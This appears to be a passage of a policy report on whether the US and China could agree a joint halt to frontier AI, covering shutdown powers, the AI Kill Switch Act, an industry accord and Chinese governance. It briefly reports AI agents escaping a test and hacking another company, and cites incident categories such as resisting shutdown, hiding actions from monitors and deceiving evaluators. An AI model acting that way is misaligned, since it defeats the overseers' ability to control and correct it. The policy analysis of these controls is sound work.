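But other parts of the administration have been more hopeful about verification. In 2025 the United States told the UN's disarmament committee that global efforts to control AI were counterproductive, but also that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". In his UN speech that year, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. A frontier data centre is easier to find than a small laboratory making biological weapons,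 because it is very large and needs a great deal of electricity, but finding it does not show what its chips are computing.

### What exactly the administration refuses

The administration's position differs across four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What officials have said or done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A global regulator | Kratsios and Trump have rejected it repeatedly | Refused |
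| Domestic licensing of AI models | Trump opposes limits on development, but the government has blocked particular models | Opposed as a general system |
| A reciprocal deal with Beijing | Sacks says nobody could verify it; Trump rejected joint safety work in early October, then announced joint guardrails in November | Possible, with unknown content |
| An exchange of warnings | Kratsios expected productive talks on shared risks; Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel | Accepted |

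The administration's position is least settled on reciprocal deals, and a joint halt would be one. Sacks has ruled it out for now. Given Trump's statements against slowing AI, he would probably refuse a halt if someone offered it today, but none of these statements covers what he would do if China accepted one and the United States could verify it.

The ability to halt AI, without an obligation to use it, would be easier to reconcile with what US officials have said. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants the United States to stay ahead while keeping the ability to intervene if AI causes trouble, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. This supports a national ability to halt AI, though Rubio did not propose sharing one with China.

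The officials also differ in what they want. Kratsios objects mainly to global institutions and considers talks with China essential. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, opposes global standards but sees benefits in coordinating with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Bessent wants American companies to produce more open-source models to compete with China's. If those companies publish the weights, as Chinese developers do, there will be more models that no later agreement could recall. Sacks is the most sceptical about a deal, but he is no longer the AI czar. Trump makes the final decision, and his public position has changed more than that of any of these officials.

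### Whether the refusal is sound

A defender of the refusal could argue that the United States is ahead in AI, and that a leading country usually has more to lose from a freeze and cannot easily regain its lead. AI is also producing medical discoveries and attracting a large share of American investment, so even a successful halt would mean large losses. The defender would weigh these losses against a danger whose size nobody can measure, and would add that nobody has yet shown how to check a rival's compliance.

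Rules written now could also be wrong. A fixed limit on training computation, for example, would soon be too loose, and China could veto a tighter one. National governments can correct their mistakes faster than an international body that needs consensus. On this view, the US should keep its lead, use its own laws against particular dangerous models, and reconsider a deal if the evidence of danger grows or someone shows that verification works.

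Critics reply that Washington cannot use American law to shut down a Chinese model. If a Chinese company lost control of its agents, American officials would have to rely on reaching someone in Beijing with the authority and means to stop the agents. The two governments would have to develop those means beforehand, because an emergency might last only a few days, too little time to train inspectors and agree on definitions. Critics therefore argue that waiting for stronger evidence makes sense only if it leaves enough time to act.

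The American lead is also a reason to negotiate soon. China has more to gain from a deal while it is behind in chips and models, so the United States can ask for more in return now than it could if its lead shrinks. Other countries may also write rules without the United States. More than 20 governments called for binding safety measures before the General Assembly in September, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) found Trump out of step even with Xi. Axios warned that after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any agreement other countries had made in response.

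The administration has a much better case against a global regulator than against a reciprocal halt with Beijing. It can reject the regulator because it distrusts the UN and wants to keep control of its own laws. To reject a reciprocal halt, it needs to show that verification is impossible or that the danger is too small to justify halting, and it has shown neither. Its critics have not shown that verification would work either, so refusing to sign a full halt today is defensible. Refusing to develop and test ways of verifying one is much harder to defend, because the tests would show whether Sacks is right.

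### Public opinion and Congress

Many Americans are more worried than their president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. In a Pew survey published in August, more than half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

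These results are weak evidence of support for a halt. Someone can want AI to slow down and still oppose Chinese inspectors in Texas, and opinion might change if people had to choose between a slower AI industry and a Chinese lead. Many people worry about jobs, electricity bills and data centres near their homes, and politicians can respond to these worries without an agreement with Beijing. Trump has mostly done this. After voters in both parties showed in November's midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre growth, he kept supporting construction but said companies should pay nearby communities.

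Large donations from the AI industry do not fully explain Trump's position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A year later, Trump was calling fears about AI safety a hoax, even though OpenAI's chief executive wanted safety measures to catch up.

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, could prepare for an agreement by creating shutdown powers, paying for research on verification, or requiring the administration to report on its talks with China. But it can't make a president negotiate one. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

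### Treaty or executive agreement

If Trump did want a deal, he could choose among several legal forms:

| Form | Approval needed in the United States | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Usually by giving the notice the treaty requires |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Usually by giving notice; related laws stay until Congress repeals them |
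| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, within existing powers | By giving notice, or sooner if the text allows |
| Political commitment | The president alone | By announcing that it no longer applies |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to obtain because it needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need support from both. Trump might be better placed to win that support than a Democratic president, because Republican senators who would oppose a Democrat's treaty with China might accept his.

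Senate approval shows broad support but does not prevent a president from withdrawing. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he needed the Senate's consent. Congress has since tried to restrict withdrawal from one treaty, with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, though no court has ruled on whether such a limit is constitutional.

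Agreements that a president makes without the Senate are quicker to sign and often quicker to abandon. President Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a nonbinding political commitment, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese negotiators know that he has abandoned both kinds of arrangement.

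In 1972 both houses of Congress approved a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers on each side while the two countries worked on a more permanent agreement. Congress could approve a temporary AI halt in the same way. It might have to, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or new legislation before the government accepts militarily significant limits on American weapons. It is unclear whether a limit on AI training would count.

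Whatever form of agreement Trump chose, he would also need authority under American law to make private companies comply. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Trump could sign a promise to Xi on his own, but if existing law did not let him stop an American company's training run, he would have to ask Congress for that power.

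## The shutdown powers Washington already has or may gain

In June 2026, the Trump administration shut down two frontier models without asking Congress for new powers. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that expressly created no licensing system for AI. An administration can therefore oppose regulation and still want the power to stop an AI system. This doesn't show whether the Trump administration would promise China to use that power. The powers it has or may soon gain differ greatly in what they could stop.

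### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which could let users discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related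 to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The second letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos no longer needed an export licence, but only approved American institutions could use it, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

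Governments usually use export controls to keep technology from particular foreign buyers, but this order cut off Canada and France as well as China. At a lunch with Trump during the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a US ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both American AI companies and the economies that build on American AI. By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

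Customers who fear another shutdown can switch to open-weight Chinese models, which no American official can turn off. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, according to National Law Review. Customers choose these models partly because of their low prices, and the June order gave them another reason. If American shutdowns push users towards models that nobody can recall, governments will be less able to halt AI.

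### An export law put to a new use

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department regularly sends similar private letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

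Neither provision fits the Anthropic case well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. Also, someone who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers, while the model stays on a server. Mayer Brown points out that the department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order.

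Critics also objected to how Lutnick used the law. He did not publish the letter, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. That feud was real but is unlikely to fully explain the order, because two weeks later officials also persuaded OpenAI, whose president is a major donor to Trump's cause, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. However, they only asked OpenAI to do this, rather than ordering it as they had with Anthropic.

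The best defence of Lutnick is that he had no better option. Just Security observed that an administration that rejects broader safety rules may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

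### A review that companies can hardly refuse

The order Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary arrangement (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

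Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet published with the order, contains the same disclaimer. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so Lutnick did not breach the order when he required a licence for Anthropic's models.

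On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* drew the same conclusion about the detailed framework that officials reportedly completed in August. A company may legally refuse to submit its model, but it knows that it could then receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that companies probably expect to lose more by resisting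 than by complying.

The government's power here comes from pressure, which limits how far it could go. Courts would quickly block a formal permit requirement that had no basis in a statute, according to another analysis in Just Security. A company may agree to delay a profitable model for two weeks to stay on good terms with the White House. A halt of several years would cost it far more and give it a much stronger reason to sue.

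The administration has kept the framework secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked it to publish the text so that Congress could use it when writing laws. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If the framework bars such sharing, officials would have to change it before American and Chinese experts could test the same models. De Mooy accepts that some tests must stay secret but would publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as the government has long done for encryption. Two governments that wanted to halt at the same point would at least need to share such thresholds with each other.

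### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would replace some of this improvisation with an explicit power. Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced it on 23 July as the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The text that Lieu posted, US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would exercise it through the government's cybersecurity agency.

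The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 60 times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below this threshold, since most took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could use these updates to lower the threshold. The bill covers companies that operate AI systems as well as those that develop them, so it could also reach an American cloud company that earned enough from hosting a Chinese model.

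Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
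- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident had occurred. The bill suggests escalating responses, from slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it and finally shutting it down. Companies might also move essential services to an earlier version of the model.

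The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check through audits or inspections. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

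*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown. However, the bill text Lieu posted might not have applied to either. It dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. Government lawyers could argue that attacking another company is not part of any test, but a law for emergencies should not leave this open. In the Anthropic case, officials feared what users might do with the models. Neither model was known to have caused harm or resisted control, so there was probably no covered incident.

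Supporters of the bill have different aims. Moran says AI should keep advancing. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that companies with reliable controls will release products faster and win more customers. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls the bill a good step but says more work is needed to prevent human extinction. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation. In the poll, 86% of voters supported requiring this kind of shutdown capability, which is different from supporting a halt to AI.

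TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the practical objection that a shutdown would also interrupt the businesses that rely on a model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure.

The objection that the executive branch should not control shutdowns is harder to answer. Before Lieu introduced his bill, the James Madison Institute warned that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies, including restrictions on speech. A power to shut models down would create the same temptation. The bill requires an incident and a report to Congress, and it allows an appeal, so it constrains officials more than Lutnick's letter did. But a hostile secretary could still find a pretext, because AI systems often pursue unintended goals in minor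 ways. Having emergency orders lapse after a few days without a judge's confirmation would reduce this danger and still let officials act quickly.

By 5 October, at least 11 members had joined Lieu as cosponsors, most of them Democrats. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, listed no votes on the bill. If both houses do not pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it.

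### The accord with the companies

Trump chose a much lighter instrument in September. On the 29th, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, requires four layers of control in each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
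2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

None of these layers obliges a company to stop a model, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty. Each company finds its own auditor, and the accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating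 ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

On 3 December, officials met the companies again and the White House announced deadlines, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold their first board committee reviews. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have met these deadlines, but they may not be able to judge the quality of the auditors.

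According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around 1 February, 120 days after he announced it. By then officials should know whether the companies have met their first deadlines, which would help them decide whether to make the accord's promises law.

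### Using these powers in a joint halt

The four instruments would contribute different things to the American half of a halt:

| Instrument | Power to stop a running model | Reach over training | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letters | Yes, but on contested legal grounds | Indirect at most | Foreign users of American models |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; companies may delay a release under pressure | None | Early access for foreign partners, if companies cooperate |
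| AI Kill Switch Act, if it passes | Yes, after a covered incident | None | Services that covered companies run abroad |
| White House accord | None | Companies monitor their own | Signatories' own models |

The United States is fairly well equipped for a short emergency. In June, one cabinet member took two of the world's most capable models offline with a letter. The government could use a similar letter to carry out an agreement to switch off a particular model after a serious accident, as long as its American developer had not published the weights.

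The gap in the government's powers over training is much larger. Lutnick's first letter treated access by Anthropic's foreign employees as an export, so a similar letter could bar foreign researchers from working on an unfinished model. This would disrupt any laboratory that employs many of them, but the laboratory could continue training with American staff. The Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down a finished system, but its developer could still train a stronger one. The accord's first layer covers training, and its auditors might eventually produce records that an agreement could use. However, the auditors work for the companies and cannot order anyone to stop.

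The United States also lacks a legal trigger that depends on what China does. Lutnick's letter rested on the risk that dangerous technology would reach the wrong users, and Lieu's bill requires an incident. If Trump and Xi agreed to stop all large training runs on the same day, before anything had gone wrong, neither ground would clearly apply, and American companies could challenge the order in court. Congress could solve this by authorising the president to suspend training above a set size for as long as China verifiably did the same. The power would expire on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

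In June, the administration chose which models to stop and when to restore them. Under a joint halt, it would have to share those decisions with Beijing, which is much harder for a government that objects to outside control. The June shutdown shows that Trump's officials will stop an American company when they think national security requires it, but they have not yet had to decide whether to do so in return for China stopping one of its own.

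## What China says it wants and what it would have to give up

Chinese leaders speak about losing control of AI far more readily than Trump does. When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said that AI must always stay under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also urged governments to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). A government that built all of this would have much of what it needs to halt an AI system. But Xi did not say what an emergency response should involve, and he set no limit on how capable AI may become.

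### What Beijing asks for

Most of the speech concerns spreading AI. Xi promoted open-source models, offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use about American controls on chips.

Earlier official texts strike a similar balance. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have equal rights to develop AI. The plan China released in July 2025, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good and asks governments to assess risks, test systems and share information about threats. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned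 the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding wanted the United Nations to lead work on robust rules.

MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, and they support that claim. But governments can coordinate on testing, standards and emergencies without stopping any AI development. None of these texts proposes a maximum size for training runs or names a capability that no country should develop.

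Beijing also objects to small clubs of countries controlling AI. The 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and in June 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). This is a problem for the MIRI draft treaty, which would put the United States and China in charge, because Beijing says it wants the UN to have the main role. But the objection is probably negotiable, since Xi has agreed to a separate AI dialogue with Trump.

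### Whether Beijing could stop a Chinese company

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, but they mainly govern services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the model from doing so and remove the content. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. Some services need a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

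These rules would let Beijing take a chatbot offline, but they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. If a Chinese company had built the experimental model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident, the Interim Measures would not have covered it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. According to OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, it also discusses a model that refused an order to shut down. The framework says companies should give each AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and have a person approve risky actions. When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any processes it left running. A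 company that did all this would have a fairly good kill switch for its agents.

But the framework is only guidance, and Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to follow a model's training. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A standards body has also written guidelines for AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly.

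The Chinese government has more power over companies than its written rules give it. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a huge industry within months. It also approved no new video games for about eight months. If Xi wanted Moonshot or DeepSeek to end a training run, a phone call would probably be enough. Trump's officials have no comparable power over American training runs.

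To halt a training run, Beijing would first have to know about it. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), local officials have reasons to build computing infrastructure and show that people use it. They may therefore not look closely at what the chips are used for. Companies with smuggled American chips also have reason to keep quiet about them. China has the authority to stop its developers, but its rules do not provide the continuous monitoring of training that a reliable halt would need.

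Some Chinese experts want to go further. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's internet regulator, proposed international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks. Governments could use them to suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models. This is close to a joint ability to halt AI, but it remains an idea among experts. Official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

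### Whether China has "already rejected" a slowdown

David Sacks told Fox News in September that China had rejected slowing down. The Associated Press report of his remarks gave no source for the claim, but he probably meant China's reaction to Amodei's essay of 12 September. Two days after the essay was published, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

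But Amodei had asked both for a global slowdown that included China and for the United States to keep its lead by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Guo was answering a question about the whole essay, and his complaint about confrontation fits the second request much better than the first. When reporters asked him the next day about the wider American warnings, he said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected slower development.

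Some analysts think China clearly refused a coordinated slowdown. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the official response as a rejection of the idea in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast. She believes Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

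The most direct support for David Sacks's view comes from Trump. Lee reports that before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Trump had an interest in saying so, because it made his own refusal look less unusual. During the visit, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, which is compatible with Trump's account but doesn't confirm it.

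Sacks was more open to a deal in May, when he said that the United States and China might find some limited common interests through talks, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. But by mid-September he was arguing, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead". He is probably right about a pause by the United States alone, but that is little evidence of what Beijing would do if both countries had to stop.

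The closest thing to a Chinese negotiating position came on 30 August, before Amodei's essay. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, said that the United States must prove its own companies follow the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before the two countries could have "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Setting a condition suggests that China has not ruled out an agreement. But Trump opposes binding rules for American companies, so the condition may have been a polite way to refuse. The voluntary accord he signed a month later includes outside auditors, though it might not satisfy Beijing.

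Views outside the government also differ. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing on 15 September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Chinese companies have said much less in public. Lee suggests they worry less about distant catastrophes than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which could put them out of business.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already examined an earlier call by Anthropic for a conditional pause. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, they noted that the company made its appeal three days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. They questioned how a company that helped the National Security Agency to use its models could credibly lead a global safety effort. They also gave four practical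 objections:

- Developers can train models secretly inside private data centres.
- Models would change several times while governments were negotiating.
- Thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups would escape any pause.
- No country wants to restrict its own capabilities.

The third objection is weak for frontier models, because few groups have enough compute to train one. The fourth closely resembles what Trump's advisers say about China. The Fudan researchers also argue that companies' promises will achieve little unless governments enforce them, which is a reason to prefer an agreement between states. Their commentary shows that some Chinese scholars doubt American motives and, like American sceptics, expect cheating, though the researchers do not speak for Beijing.

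The evidence shows that Beijing disliked Amodei's terms, but not that it has refused a reciprocal halt, which the US government had not offered. China has not offered one either, despite years of speeches about keeping AI under control. If Trump proposed the MIRI draft now, Xi would probably reject it.

### What Beijing could gain

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear powerful AI. In a September essay, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with threats to the political system. One of Chen's examples, as Lee describes it, is a convincing fake involving a senior leader, which could spread quickly and cause unrest. Lee concludes that the main debate in China is about how to reconcile fast adoption with party control, whereas Americans argue about how fast to develop new capabilities. Chen wanted stronger party leadership, better monitoring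 and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing down.

Still, the Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate independent newspapers, so it is unlikely to welcome an AI system it can't control. In Kelly and Feng's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026), Emily Feng makes the simpler point that it is arguably not in China's interest to build a model that could turn on humanity.

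American AI may worry Beijing more than Chinese AI does. Chen warned that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to exploit software flaws to attack China's critical infrastructure. China can improve its defences, but it cannot stop those companies from training stronger models, which a reciprocal halt could do. Because American companies lead, a limit at today's frontier would restrict them first.

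China might also give up less than the United States by halting training. Its "AI+" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Factories, hospitals and offices could do much of this with existing models. The armed forces would be harder to persuade. They have pursued what they call "intelligentization" for more than a decade, and Lee finds little evidence in their public doctrine that anyone favours restraint.

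### What Beijing would give up

China would first have to give up its attempt to catch up. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index. The article suggests that a country closing a gap so quickly is unlikely to agree to slow down. Under a halt, the United States would still have many more chips, which it could use to run more copies of existing models. China has long refused to negotiate nuclear limits with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. Chinese officials could similarly argue that the country with the most chips should stop first.

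Limiting open-weight models would be another large concession. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese base models, according to the Trivium China Podcast, so developers around the world depend on Chinese work. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares releasing open-weight models to Mao's strategy of surrounding cities from the countryside. He wants Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to bring more countries into its orbit. A ban on training stronger models would leave published models available, but China would lose the steady supply of improvements that attracts these developers. It would also have to stop its companies from publishing any new model that crossed an agreed danger threshold.

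Officials have begun to recognise the risk. An earlier version of the safety framework warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed that developers assess such flaws more thoroughly, a remedy Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. By late October 2026, China had new export controls on AI, and Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. But in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind.

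A halt would also have to overcome Chinese officials' suspicion that safety is an excuse to hold China back. Framework 3.0 lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk, according to OhmyNews. On this view, the United States is already making AI less safe by withholding chips. American proposals that combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls, as Amodei's does, therefore confirm the suspicion. It is a reasonable one, since Amodei openly says he wants the United States to stay ahead.

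China would also have to admit foreign inspectors, and its record on this is mixed. It has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member. In July 2021, however, it rejected a World Health Organization plan to study the origins of COVID-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Schaefer expects that Beijing would again shut outsiders out after a serious AI accident and withhold information about it. China would find it easier to accept inspections that it and the United States had agreed on in advance, and that took place in both countries, than an investigation that singled it out.

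### Whether China would sign and then cheat

Many American sceptics worry more that China would sign an agreement and break it than that it would refuse to sign. Feng says Trump and his advisers fear that China might make a promise, "flake out", and use the time to overtake a United States that had kept its word.

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* cites the 2015 Paris climate agreement as proof. It says the United States promised steep cuts at once, while China promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030 and then did "absolutely nothing". Its description of the pledges is roughly right. The United States pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's pledge allowed its emissions to keep growing for up to 15 years.

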